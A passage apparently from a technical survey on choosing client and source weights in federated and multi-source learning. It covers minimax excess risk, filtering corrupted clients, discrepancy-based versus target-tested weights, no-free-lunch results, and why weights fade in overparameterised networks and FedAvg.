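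In practice, the server has to estimate the lowest achievable loss. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023) estimate it for each distribution during training. They prove that the gradient bias caused by errors in these estimates stays under control. The lowest achievable loss is harder to estimate for small clients with flexible models. A neural network may fit 100 shuffled labels perfectly, so its training loss is close to zero and subtracting it removes almost none of the noise. The estimate then has to come from examples that the network did not train on. Client C has only 100 examples in total, and even if all of them were used to estimate an error rate near 25%, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

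Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that some of this cost is unavoidable. They assume that one classifier is the best possible on every client, and that each label differs from its prediction with a probability below one half. The learner may choose where to sample next and may return a different classifier for each client. Without noise, coming within ε of the best error on all N clients takes about (d + N)/ε examples. If a quarter of the labels are noisy, the total is at least of order

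d/ε + N · min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term is the number of examples needed to check whether a classifier is already good enough on each client. The learner can compare error rates directly, which takes about 1/ε² examples per client, or learn the best classifier for that client, which takes about d/ε. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% by direct comparison takes several thousand examples from a client.

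If the learner must come within ε of each client's lowest achievable error without knowing what that error is, the worst-case bound gains another term, N√d/ε. With d = 100, N = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the total is 2,000 examples without noise and 21,000 with it (1,000 + 10,000 + 10,000). Hanashiro and colleagues show that learning from excess losses can take many more examples than the noise-free rates imply, even when the clients agree on the best classifier.

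Subtracting each client's lowest achievable error does not help with reversed labels. In the two federations, the lowest achievable recorded error is 10% on every client, so the largest excess is 50 points for model f and 5 points for model g. Minimax regret therefore selects g in both federations.

### Comparing the shared model with each client's own

Using the model the client has just trained as the reference takes less computation. In *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) define a client's gap as the shared model's loss minus the loss of the client's own model from before the last averaging, both measured on the client's training data. They call this a generalisation gap, although it does not compare training data with validation data. They want the shared model to work well on a new client whose data differ from those of all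 participants.

The weights start equal. In each round, the server raises the weights of clients with above-average gaps, lowers the others, sets negative weights to zero and rescales the weights to sum to one. The largest increase before rescaling starts at 0.05 and shrinks steadily during training. The introduction describes the weights as inversely proportional to the gaps, which contradicts the algorithm.

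Suppose the shared model's losses on clients A, B and C are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90, and the clients' own models have losses of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.85. The gaps between the shared model's losses and the clients' own are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The weights change from one third each to 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so client C's weight falls despite its high loss. If C's own model instead has a loss of 0.10, C's gap is 0.80, the largest of the three, and its weight rises to 0.38.

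The theory behind the rule is incomplete. The bound for a new client contains that client's distance from each participant, which nobody can measure in advance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues replace this term with the variance of the gaps. They argue that the two have approximately the same minimiser, which is a strong assumption about an unseen client.

They tested the rule on image collections with several styles or locations, holding out one style or location at a time. Averaged over three collections, accuracy was 65.1% with the rule, 63.1% with FedAvg and 62.6% with ARFL. Equal weights alone reached 63.8%, so about a third of the gain over FedAvg came from no longer weighting clients by sample count. On DomainNet, accuracy was 60.2% with the rule, 57.3% with FedAvg and 58.0% with ARFL. No client in these tests had corrupted data, so the tests show the benefit of serving unusual clients but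 not the risk.

Wu and colleagues tested the same rule with wrong labels, again reporting the lower of the accuracies on common and rare images.

| Data, and share of clients with wrong labels | FedAvg | Gap-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of clients | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of clients | 59.0% | 41.2% |
| Brain scans, 20% of clients | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Skin images, 10% of clients | 37.8% | 48.0% |

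The results in the first row vary widely between runs, but the drop in accuracy in the second is clear. A likely reason is that a client's own model can partly fit the wrong labels while the shared model does not, which creates a large gap. This may be less of a problem on the medical images, where training started from a network already trained on other images. Adding a filter for wrong labels did not reliably help, and on the skin images it lowered the gap-based method's accuracy from 48.0% to 22.7%.

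*FedPCA* separates the two decisions. The server combines the loss with the measure of group separation only to identify clients with wrong labels. It weights each remaining client by its sample count times a factor that is larger when the groups are harder to separate, so a high loss never directly raises a client's weight. The method still relies on wrong labels producing an unusual combination of loss and separation, and it would treat the two federations above alike.

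### Assuming that most clients are clean

The pairwise filter of Konstantinov and colleagues relies on a majority of clean clients that share the target distribution, instead of on trusted data. It accepts a client whose dataset is close to at least half of the other clients' datasets. Let each client have k examples, and let s bound the difference between a clean client's training loss and the expected risk, for all models at once. Typically s is of order 1/√k. The guarantee then follows in four steps.

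1. Two clean clients' losses differ by at most 2s on any model. With 2s as the threshold, every clean client passes, because at least half of the other clients are clean.
2. A corrupted client that passes is within 2s of at least half of the others. The other corrupted clients are too few to make up that half, so at least one of these neighbours is clean. The corrupted client's loss is therefore within 3s of the expected risk on every model.
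3. Corrupted clients make up at most a fraction β of the accepted data. If s_G is the sampling error of all the clean data together, the average loss on the accepted data is within s_G + 3βs of the expected risk.
4. Minimising this average gives an excess risk of at most 2s_G + 6βs, because the error can affect both the chosen model and the best one.

The learner does not need to know β, and if every client is clean, the bound reduces to the usual one for pooled data. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can inspect all the datasets before choosing which clients to corrupt, because the fourth root of β then replaces β in the proven rate. For β = 0.2, this change raises the corruption term from 0.2/√k to about 0.67/√k, though Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the increase comes from their method of proof.

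If each clean client has enough data, the excess risk approaches zero even when a fixed share of clients is corrupt. The corruption term, of order β/√k, is still well above the lower bound of order β/k, which holds for any number of clients.

More data per client cannot make up for the lack of a clean majority. If half of the clients agree on one labelling and the other half on its reverse, either half could be the clean one. When most clients are corrupted, a majority rule can favour them. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) reports such a failure for FedASL, which favours clients near the median. When three of the five clients were unreliable, FedASL gave each unreliable client a weight of 0.31 and each reliable one 0.04.

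As datasets grow, the filter becomes more likely to reject honest clients whose data differ from the others'. Ignoring constants, its threshold is 2/√k, where k is the number of examples per client, so it falls from 0.2 with 100 examples to 0.02 with 10,000. An honest client whose discrepancy from the others is 0.05 would usually pass with the smaller datasets and fail with the larger ones. In the two federations above, client C's discrepancy from A and B is at least 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would reject C in both, although it should do so only where C's labels are reversed.

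## Measuring distance or testing on target data, and what learning the weights costs

A learner can use labelled examples from the target to determine what the clients' losses cannot. It can measure how far each client's data lie from the target's, as Konstantinov and Lampert do, or train several models and test them on the target examples. Mansour and colleagues argue for testing, because distances to single clients can lead to the wrong weights, and distances to mixtures take a lot of target data to estimate.

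### Three equally distant sources

Their counterexample has three sources with equally many examples. The target is the even mixture of sources 1 and 2, and all three sources have the same discrepancy from it. Konstantinov and Lampert's objective is this common discrepancy plus λ√V. The discrepancy term doesn't depend on the weights, so minimising the objective means minimising V, which gives each source a weight of one third for every positive λ. But with plenty of data, the best weights are one half each for sources 1 and 2 and zero for source 3.

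To see the damage, suppose the class contains only two models, f and g, with these expected error rates:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Target | All three, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 36.7% |
| Model g | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33.3% |

Each source has a discrepancy of 20 points from the target. Training with equal weights picks g, which is 10 points worse on the target than f, and more data from the sources would not change that.

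Sources 1 and 2 differ from the target in opposite directions, so their differences cancel in the mixture. A weighted sum of separate discrepancies does not account for this cancellation, and neither does the joint objective of Deng and colleagues. Model f's error rate on each source is 20 points away from its error rate on the target, so the worst model contributes at least 20 points to that objective for any weights.

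### What it costs to estimate a distance

One repair is to estimate the discrepancy between the target and the whole mixture D_α, and choose weights that make the training loss plus this discrepancy small. In the example, the discrepancy is zero at the best weights. But discrepancy is a maximum over all models in the class, so the estimate must be accurate for every model at once. With m_T labelled target examples and VC dimension d, the estimate's error can be of order √(d/m_T).

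The bound that Mansour and colleagues prove for the repaired method contains this term of order √(d/m_T) no matter how much data the sources have. Training on the target examples alone gives an excess risk of the same order, so the guarantee is no better than for ignoring the sources. The bound improves if the target is known to be one of the sources and that source gets a large weight.

The estimated discrepancy can be large even when the true discrepancy is zero. If labels are coin tosses, every model is wrong on half of all fresh examples. But a class that can fit any labelling of 100 target examples contains a model that makes no errors on them. The estimated discrepancy between that target sample and a very large sample from the same distribution is then about 0.5. When Mansour and colleagues trained a large network on photographs of office objects with an unbounded loss, the estimated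 discrepancies were infinite, so they had to leave the distance-based method out of that comparison.

The √(d/m_T) term describes the worst case, and rough distance estimates can still be useful. For example, Konstantinov and Lampert's weights reduced the error on product reviews with only 100 reference reviews per product.

### Choosing the weights by target error

The alternative that Mansour and colleagues propose has three steps.

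1. Choose a grid of weight vectors with spacing ε, as in the covering argument.
2. For each grid point, train the model that minimises the weighted empirical risk.
3. Keep the trained model with the lowest loss on the target examples.

The learner uses the target examples only to compare finished models, so the number of examples it needs depends on the number of candidates, not on the richness of the class. The proof follows.

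1. The grid needs at most K = (N/ε)^(N−1) points. The trained models do not depend on the target sample, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average lies from its mean, applies to each of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K losses on the target sample are within B√(ln(2K/δ)/(2m_T)) of the true target risks. The chosen model's target risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice this amount.
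2. Let α* be the weights for which 2S + 2M, the sampling and mismatch terms, is smallest. The model trained at the nearest grid point comes within 2Bε of the lowest weighted training loss at α*.
3. The earlier inequality L_T(ĥ) ≤ L_T(h_T) + 2S + 2M then holds for this model with 2Bε added.

The chosen model h therefore satisfies

L_T(h) ≤ L_T(h_T) + 2S + 2M + 2Bε + B√(2 ln(2K/δ)/m_T),

with S and M taken at α*. Up to logarithms, ln K grows in proportion to N, and the last term is of order √(N/m_T). The VC dimension affects only S, which shrinks as the sources supply more data.

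With three sources, 1,000 target examples, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the penalty for choosing the weights is 0.17. For a class with d = 100, the corresponding bound on the excess error from training on the target alone is about 1.7, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The method has a better guarantee than training on target data alone when N is smaller than d and m_T is much larger than N. Mansour and colleagues consider the first condition realistic, since applications have at most a few hundred sources and models often have millions of parameters. The second condition fails with 1,000 phones and 1,000 target examples, because √(N/m_T) is then 1 and the guarantee is vacuous however large d is.

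Mansour and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a penalty of this order in general. For every learner, there is a problem on which the penalty is at least a constant times √(N/m_T), even with unlimited data from every source and a target that is an exact mixture of the sources. Such a problem has N/2 inputs and two sources for each, one that always labels the input 1 and one that always labels it 0. The target mixes the two sources in each pair almost evenly, so the best label for each input depends on which of its two sources has slightly more weight.

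A learner can find out which source that is only from target examples, and each input has about 2m_T/N of them. With so few, it cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about √(N/m_T) of the pair's weight, and a wrong guess raises the error rate by about as much. In the proof as written, each source also covers all the other inputs, with random labels. This would shrink the rise in error by a factor of N/2, but the argument works if each source produces only its own input.

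The main drawback is the amount of training. Even with a coarse grid of ε = 0.1, the formula for K gives 900 training runs for three sources and 10^18 for ten. Mansour and colleagues offer two variants that need less computation.

The first, LMSA-Boost, combines the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. In each round, the learner draws a few weight vectors at random, trains a model with each, and adds to the combination the model that lowers the target loss most. If the loss is convex and does not change too abruptly, the best combination has a guarantee of the same order as the grid method's.

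The second, LMSA-Min-Max, replaces the grid with a game:

min over h and α, max over γ ≥ 0 and h′, of L̂_T(h) + γ[L̂_α(h) − L̂_α(h′)],

where L̂_T is the average loss on the target examples. If some h′ has a lower weighted loss than h, the bracket is positive and a large γ makes the objective as large as one likes. The minimising player must therefore choose an h that is optimal for some weights, and among such models it prefers the one with the lowest target loss. For strictly convex losses, the game has the same solution as a search over all weight vectors. The objective is not jointly convex in h and α, however, so gradient methods may not find this solution.

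### Tests on regression and digits

Mansour and colleagues first tried LMSA-Min-Max on an artificial regression problem with 100 features. Four sources had 10,000 examples each, and the target was a mixture of them with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A learner given these weights reaches a loss of 4.47 (all losses here are multiplied by 1,000).

| Target examples | LMSA-Min-Max | Target data only |
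|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.15 | 13.16 |
| 100 | 4.85 | 33.33 |
| 200 | 4.80 | 9.13 |
| 300 | 4.66 | 6.73 |
| 400 | 4.74 | 6.06 |

The gap at 100 examples exaggerates the benefit. With as many examples as features, a linear model has just enough parameters to fit the noise exactly, which probably explains why training on the target alone did worse with 100 examples than with 50. The other rows still show a clear gain, though it shrinks as the target sample grows.

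The second test used four collections of digit images: MNIST (handwritten), MNIST-M (the same digits on coloured backgrounds), SVHN (house numbers) and SynthDigits (computer-generated). Each collection in turn was the target, with 1,280 labelled examples, while the other three supplied 20,000 each. The figures are percentage accuracies, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points over ten runs.

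| Method | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SynthDigits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 96.4 | 86.3 | 77.7 | 88.5 |
| Sources and target pooled | 98.6 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| Konstantinov and Lampert's weights | 98.4 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| Grid method | 98.5 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| LMSA-Min-Max | 98.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 91.7 |

The distance-based weights did about as well as testing on target data on MNIST and SVHN, but they were about a point behind on SynthDigits and three to five points behind on MNIST-M, where they also did worse than using the target data alone. Mansour and colleagues tried two ways of using the target examples for their own methods and the distance-based one, and reported the better result, which slightly favours these methods over the simple baselines. On the office photographs, their best variant beat the best simple baseline by less than a point for each of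 the three targets.

### Combining distances with tests

A learner can compute distances before training, once per client, and then train a single model. This matters in a federation, where every extra training run adds many rounds of communication. The target's owner also does not have to share any examples. Testing can protect the target data too, if the owner runs the tests and reports only the losses, but it requires training all the candidate models first.

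Konstantinov and Lampert combine the two approaches, because they cross-validate λ, which amounts to choosing among a few weight vectors by target error. With ten values of λ and 1,000 target examples, the selection penalty is 0.11, and it does not grow with the number of clients. This assumes the learner does not also use the test examples to estimate the distances.

In the three-source example, every value of λ gives the same weights, so testing different values cannot help. But the learner could also try leaving out each source in turn. Leaving out source 3 gives the right answer, and the three extra candidates barely change the penalty. The learner can use distances or prior knowledge to draw up a short list of weight vectors, then choose between them by testing on the target data.

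### What a ranking of the clients is worth

If the learner has little or no target data, it must choose the weights from the clients' data alone. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies this problem in a setting that looks favourable because all clients and the target share the same best classifier, so no client's labels are systematically wrong. Clients differ in how informative their data are about that classifier.

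Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent ρ. A client has exponent ρ if, for every classifier in the class,

excess risk on the target ≤ C · (excess risk on the client)^(1/ρ),

where C is a constant. If a classifier's excess risk on the client is 0.01, its excess risk on the target is at most 0.01C for ρ = 1 and 0.1C for ρ = 2. Roughly, m examples from a client with exponent ρ are worth m^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 examples with ρ = 2 are worth about 100.

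Discrepancy can be large even when ρ is 1. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the correct label changes at 1/2. The target's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the client's are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The discrepancy is 0.25 for classifiers that split the line at a point. But a classifier's error rate on the target is never more than twice its error rate on the client, so the client's data are almost as useful as target data.

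The achievable rate also depends on label noise through the Bernstein condition, whose exponent β runs from 0 to 1. With m target examples, the excess risk is of order m^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/√m for β = 0 and 1/m for β = 1.

Now suppose the learner knows the clients' exponents. Up to logarithms, it can do no better in the worst case than to pool the t closest datasets for the best choice of t. If these datasets have n_t examples in all and an average exponent ρ̄_t, weighted by sample size, the excess risk is of order

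n_t^(−1/((2−β)ρ̄_t)).

For example, let β = 0, and let 100 clients hold 100 examples each. Ten clients have ρ = 1 and the rest have ρ = 4. Ignoring constants, pooling the ten clients with ρ = 1 gives a bound of 0.03, while pooling all 100 gives 0.29. Leaving out 90% of the data improves the bound, even though every client has the same best classifier.

The learner can achieve this without knowing the exponents, β or the best t, as long as it can rank the clients by closeness to the target. For every t, it pools the t closest datasets and lists the classifiers that do almost as well on the pooled data as the best classifier for that data. It then returns any classifier on all the lists. The shared best classifier is very likely to be on every list, and the list for the best t contains only good classifiers. The ranking need not be exact, because swapping two clients on the same side of the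 best cut-off does little harm. Prior knowledge may supply such a ranking, for instance when data drift over time and recent data are more relevant.

### Why no learner can do as well without the ranking

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the ranking can be necessary. Suppose β is below 1, every client has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, and there are enough clients. Then a learner without the ranking cannot guarantee an excess risk below a constant times m_T^(−1/(2−β)), the order it could reach with the target examples alone. A learner with the ranking can reach any desired accuracy on the same problems.

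A simplified example shows why. Suppose half of the target's cases have the same input, and the learner does not know its correct label. Ten good clients each hold three examples of this input, all labelled correctly. Another 100,000 clients each hold three examples of it, but their labels are correct only 50.05% of the time. By chance, about 12,500 of these noisy clients have three correct labels and about 12,500 have three wrong ones. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 160, so the ten good clients are not noticeable. A majority vote over all the labels picks the wrong label about 27% of the time. A learner that knows which clients are good needs data from only one of them to find the correct label.

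Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether more examples per client would let a learner work out the ranking on its own. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) prove that no fixed number of examples per client is always enough. Their construction, however, requires at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) clients with n examples each. For β = 1/2 and n = 10, that is ten billion clients, so the theorem has little bearing on a federation of hospitals. Hanneke and Xu also consider so many sources unrealistic, and they ask whether the task can be impossible even when the number of clients grows only polynomially with n.

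### When pooling suffices

Pooling needs no ranking, and there are three conditions under which it is close to the best possible in this setting.

- Label noise is low (β = 1). This holds, for example, if at every input the label agrees with the best classifier with a probability clearly above one half.
- A fixed share of all the examples comes from clients with small transfer exponents. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a bound for pooling that depends on the median exponent, or any other quantile, so a minority of distant clients does limited harm.
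- There are few clients compared with the number of examples per client. Hanneke and Xu note that pooling is then nearly optimal, up to logarithmic factors.

All three rely on a shared best classifier. Without one, pooled data can have low noise and still favour the wrong label, as a calculation by Chen and Feng illustrates. At an input where 55% of the target's labels and 80% of the source's are positive, an even mixture has 67.5% positive labels. The gap between positive and negative labels grows from 10 to 35 points, which makes the right answer easier to learn. If only 20% of the source's labels were positive, the mixture would have 37.5%. The wrong label would then lead by 25 points, so the mixture would still be easier to learn than the target.

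When labels are noisy, a single large source can make pooling fail even if the source and target share a best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a case with β = 0, 100 target examples and 80,000 source examples. The pooled model's expected excess error on the target is at least 25 percentage points, while training on the target alone gives an error of order 1/√100, or 0.1. Pooling works well if the source is treated as the target instead, so the best way to combine the two datasets depends on which one is the target.

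Pooling is also not always the best choice for a learner without a ranking. Suppose one client has 100 labels for an input, 90% of them correct, and 10,000 other clients have 100 coin-toss labels each. A majority vote over all the labels is wrong about 47% of the time. Hanneke and Xu describe a method that examines each dataset separately and discards only the classifiers that this dataset clearly rules out. In the example, the learner could ignore every client with fewer than 75 labels in agreement. The chance that any coin-toss client passes this test is below 1%, and the informative client almost always passes. This rule would be dangerous if clients could have systematically wrong labels, since one such client would be enough to mislead the learner.

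### When two sources are enough to cause trouble

The impossibility results for a shared best classifier need a huge number of clients. If the best model differs between sources, two sources are enough for an impossibility result. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) consider a learner that estimates d parameters of the target from m_T target examples and n examples from each source. Each source's parameters may differ from the target's by an unknown distance. The cost of adaptation is the worst-case ratio, over all distances, of the learner's squared error to the best squared error achievable when the distances are known.

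With one source, not knowing its distance from the target increases the learner's squared error by at most a logarithmic factor, because the learner only has to decide whether to use the source. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, the factor is of order n/(d·m_T) whenever that exceeds 1. For d = 10, m_T = 100 target examples and n = 100,000 examples per source, the squared error can be about 100 times what it would be with known distances.

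Suppose one source has exactly the target's parameters, while the other differs in a single parameter by half the standard error of the target's own estimate. The target data cannot reliably identify the matching source. With a noise variance of 1 per parameter in each example, the squared error is about d/n = 0.0001 if the matching source is known, but of order 1/m_T = 0.01 if it is not. More source data would lower only the first figure, widening the gap between them.

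Learning which source to use can still be worthwhile. In this example, training on the target data alone gives a squared error of about d/m_T = 0.1. Chakraborty and Maity show that choosing among K candidate sets of sources on held-out target data adds a squared error of order min(ln K, d)/m_T. Two sources allow four candidate sets, including the empty one, so the added error is about 0.014, ignoring constants. A learner that chooses this way cannot match one that knows the distances, but it does much better than one trained on the target data alone.

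The cost grows with the number of sources. Chakraborty and Maity prove that the cost is at least of order N/d if each source has as many examples as the target. Selection on held-out data keeps the cost bounded when N is at most of order √d, and they leave open what is possible when N is between √d and d.

A ranking also helps here by reducing the number of candidate sets from 2^N to N + 1, but even the smaller selection penalty, of order ln N/m_T, can exceed the error of a learner that knows the distances. Chakraborty and Maity therefore adapt Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure. The learner adds sources in order of closeness and, after each addition, computes an estimate with a confidence region that allows for sampling error. It stops when the regions no longer all share a point, since the newest source must then have pulled the estimate away from the target. This reduces the penalty to a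 logarithmic factor for any number of sources, without setting aside target examples for a separate test.

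## Whether the weights still matter when the model is a neural network

The bounds describe a model that exactly minimises a weighted sum of losses, but a trained neural network can differ from that model. A large network can fit every training example, in which case it minimises the weighted sum for any positive weights. FedAvg averages parameters after many local steps, so the weights in its averaging step are not weights on the losses. Training also uses random batches, so a client's influence depends on how often its examples appear and on how heavily their losses are weighted.

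### When one model fits every client

A model with zero loss on every training example minimises the weighted training loss for any choice of client weights, because losses cannot be negative. Usually many such models exist, and the training algorithm determines which one the learner gets.

The sampling bound also stops being useful for comparing weights. If a model class can fit any labels on the training examples, then for any random signs it contains a model that errs on exactly the examples with sign +1. These examples carry half of the total weight on average, so when the loss is the error rate, R(α) is 1/2 and 2R(α) is 1, whatever the weights. Only the confidence term still depends on √V, but the bound guarantees nothing even without that term, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

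*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) showed that weights can lose their effect in practice. Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones in this respect. The result was similar when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit those too.

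The effect of the weights faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Practitioners usually stop after three or four, while the weights still have an effect.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the effect of the weights fades for linear models with more parameters than examples. With squared loss, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only the coefficients of this combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one model that fits every example, so any weights that bring the training loss to zero lead to the same model.

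In a small example with two clients, a larger weight makes the model fit that client faster and, with an L2 penalty, leaves a smaller final error. Each client has one example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both labels are 1. A linear model starts with both parameters at zero and is trained in very small steps to minimise half the weighted squared error. At training time t, the prediction error on client i is exp(−α_i t), where α_i is the client's weight. Adding an L2 penalty of μ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector leaves a final error of μ/(α_i + μ) instead of zero.

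| Training | Error on client 1, weight 0.9 | Error on client 2, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at t = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Stopped at t = 100 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| To the end, with μ = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| To the end, with μ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the weights determine how quickly the model fits each client, but not where training ends.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks trained with squared loss. The weights can change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. At any test point, the final difference between the predictions from weighted and unweighted training shrinks as the network gets wider. The theory covers only networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and practical networks may not behave this way.

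Classification usually uses logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction matters. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear models that can separate the two classes, this direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier for any weights that stay between fixed positive limits. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, so it takes a million steps to reach half its value at 1,000 steps. If no linear model separates the data, the weights do change the final model.

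All these results require positive weights. A client with zero weight has no effect on training, so excluding a client can still change the final model. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples from one class changed the predictions, while reducing their weight did not. For a network that fits all its training data, which clients are included therefore matters more than their exact weights.

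Rules based on training losses also stop working when every client's training loss is zero, because the formulas for ARFL and for AFL with a χ² penalty then give pooled weights. A client with shuffled labels would regain its full share once the network had memorised its labels. ARFL avoids this only if it excludes the client before that happens, so that the network never fits those labels.

### Stopping early and regularising

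Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examine the period in which weights do help. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps for the two rare ones. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it could tell both pairs apart by about step 70.

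Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain this with a simplified model in which the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones. Unweighted training takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Giving each rare example √R times the weight of a common one removes the delay. For R = 10, that is a factor of 3.2, while a target in which all classes are equally common would require a factor of 10. The weights that equalise learning speed therefore differ from those that match the target. Small clients with unusual data may be at a similar disadvantage, although this result is about classes, not clients.

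Regularisation restores the effect of weights only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network with an L2 penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted, unpenalised training by at most order √ε. The small example shows the same pattern, with both clients' errors close to zero at μ = 0.001. At μ = 0.1 the two errors clearly differ, but the model fits both clients worse.

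In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They object that the strength of the penalty partly determines how much the weights count, and that nobody knows how to choose one to suit the other. Early stopping has the same drawback. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting did not clearly beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

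Using a smaller model is another way to make the weights matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. It studies weights for retraining only a network's last layer, in the regime where the model has too few parameters to fit all the training data.

### Averaging parameters instead of losses

In FedAvg, even a model that cannot fit all the data may not minimise the weighted loss the operator intended. Let client i's loss be (c_i/2)(w − θ_i)², where w is the model's only parameter, θ_i is the client's best value for it and c_i is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to θ_i by 1 − ηc_i. After τ_i local steps, the client has covered a fraction

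a_i = 1 − (1 − ηc_i)^τ_i

of the distance from w to θ_i. Averaging the returned parameters moves the shared model by Σ_i α_i a_i(θ_i − w). Training therefore settles at

w = Σ_i α_i a_i θ_i / Σ_i α_i a_i,

while the weighted loss has its minimum at Σ_i α_i c_i θ_i / Σ_i α_i c_i.

Suppose client A has 1,000 examples and θ = 0, client C has 100 examples and θ = 1, and both curvatures are 1. With batches of 50, one pass over the data takes 20 steps for A and two for C. For η = 0.1, a is 0.878 for A and 0.19 for C. Under equal weights the minimum is at 0.5, but FedAvg settles at 0.18, as if C had a weight of 0.18. Under pooled weights C's intended weight is 0.09 but its actual weight is 0.02, because A's larger dataset increases both its averaging weight and its number of steps.

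The bounds for this model should therefore use the actual weights. The operator who chose equal weights expects an effective sample size of 364. With the actual weights of 0.82 and 0.18, it is about 1,010, so the sampling error is smaller than expected, but the model represents a different mixture of clients from the one the operator chose.

This problem is usually called objective inconsistency. *Generalization in Federated Learning* lists FedNova, a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues, as a remedy that normalises the averaging. The basic idea is to divide each client's update by its number of local steps. In the example, with equal weights and η = 0.01, this changes client C's actual weight from 0.10 to 0.52, close to the intended 0.5. With η = 0.1, the corrected weight is too high, at 0.68, because client A's later steps are much shorter than its first ones.

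Giving clients equal numbers of steps does not solve the problem if their curvatures differ. If client C's curvature is 4 and both clients take 20 steps with η = 0.1, the weighted loss has its minimum at 0.8, but FedAvg converges to 0.53. With many local steps, each client nearly reaches its own optimum, so the average barely depends on how quickly each client's loss rises away from that optimum.

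### Learned weights that shrink the model

*Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedLAW, a method that chooses the averaging weights directly and needs a proxy dataset that represents the target. In each round, the server forms the model γ Σ_i λ_i w^i, where the λ_i sum to one and the total weight γ can be less than one. It adjusts γ and the λ_i to lower the loss on the proxy data.

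Multiplying every loss by 0.95 does not move the minimum, but multiplying the averaged parameters by 0.95 changes the model. If g is the average client update, w_t − Σ_i λ_i w^i, the new model is

w_{t+1} = w_t − γg − (1 − γ)w_t.

The last term pulls the parameters towards zero. In the quadratic example, FedAvg with this factor settles at the minimum of

Σ_i α_i a_i (w − θ_i)²/2 + ((1 − γ)/γ) w²/2,

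so shrinking acts as an L2 penalty. With equal weights, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the result moves from 0.18 to 0.16.

Shrinking alone improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a small network with learned γ and pooled relative weights, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.5% when clients had similar data and from 65.4% to 70.3% when their data differed more. The learned γ was about 0.95 in both cases. Ordinary L2 regularisation during local training provided part of the same benefit, bringing FedAvg to 68.7% when clients had similar data.

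The full method also learns the relative weights. With a larger network, FedLAW reached 80.5% when clients were similar and 52.8% when they were very different, compared with 74.6% and 46.0% for FedAvg. Fine-tuning FedAvg's model on the proxy data gave only 74.7% and 47.6%, so access to extra data does not explain the gains. But adjusting relative weights can help little when clients are similar and of comparable size, so the six-point gain for similar clients probably comes mostly from shrinking. FedLAW's results are therefore weaker evidence for choosing client weights carefully than they first appear.

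Li, Lin and colleagues isolated the relative weights in a separate experiment with ten clients that had balanced classes and ten that did not. In the first two rounds, almost all the learned weight went to the balanced clients, whose updates pointed in more similar directions. When they returned to weights based on sample counts after the early rounds, final accuracy was about the same as with learned weights throughout, so here too the weights mattered mostly early in training.

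*FedLWS* (2025) computes a shrinking factor for each layer without proxy data. A layer shrinks more if its average update is large relative to its parameters or if the clients' updates disagree. The relative weights can come from sample counts or any other rule.

### Sampling a source more often or scaling its loss

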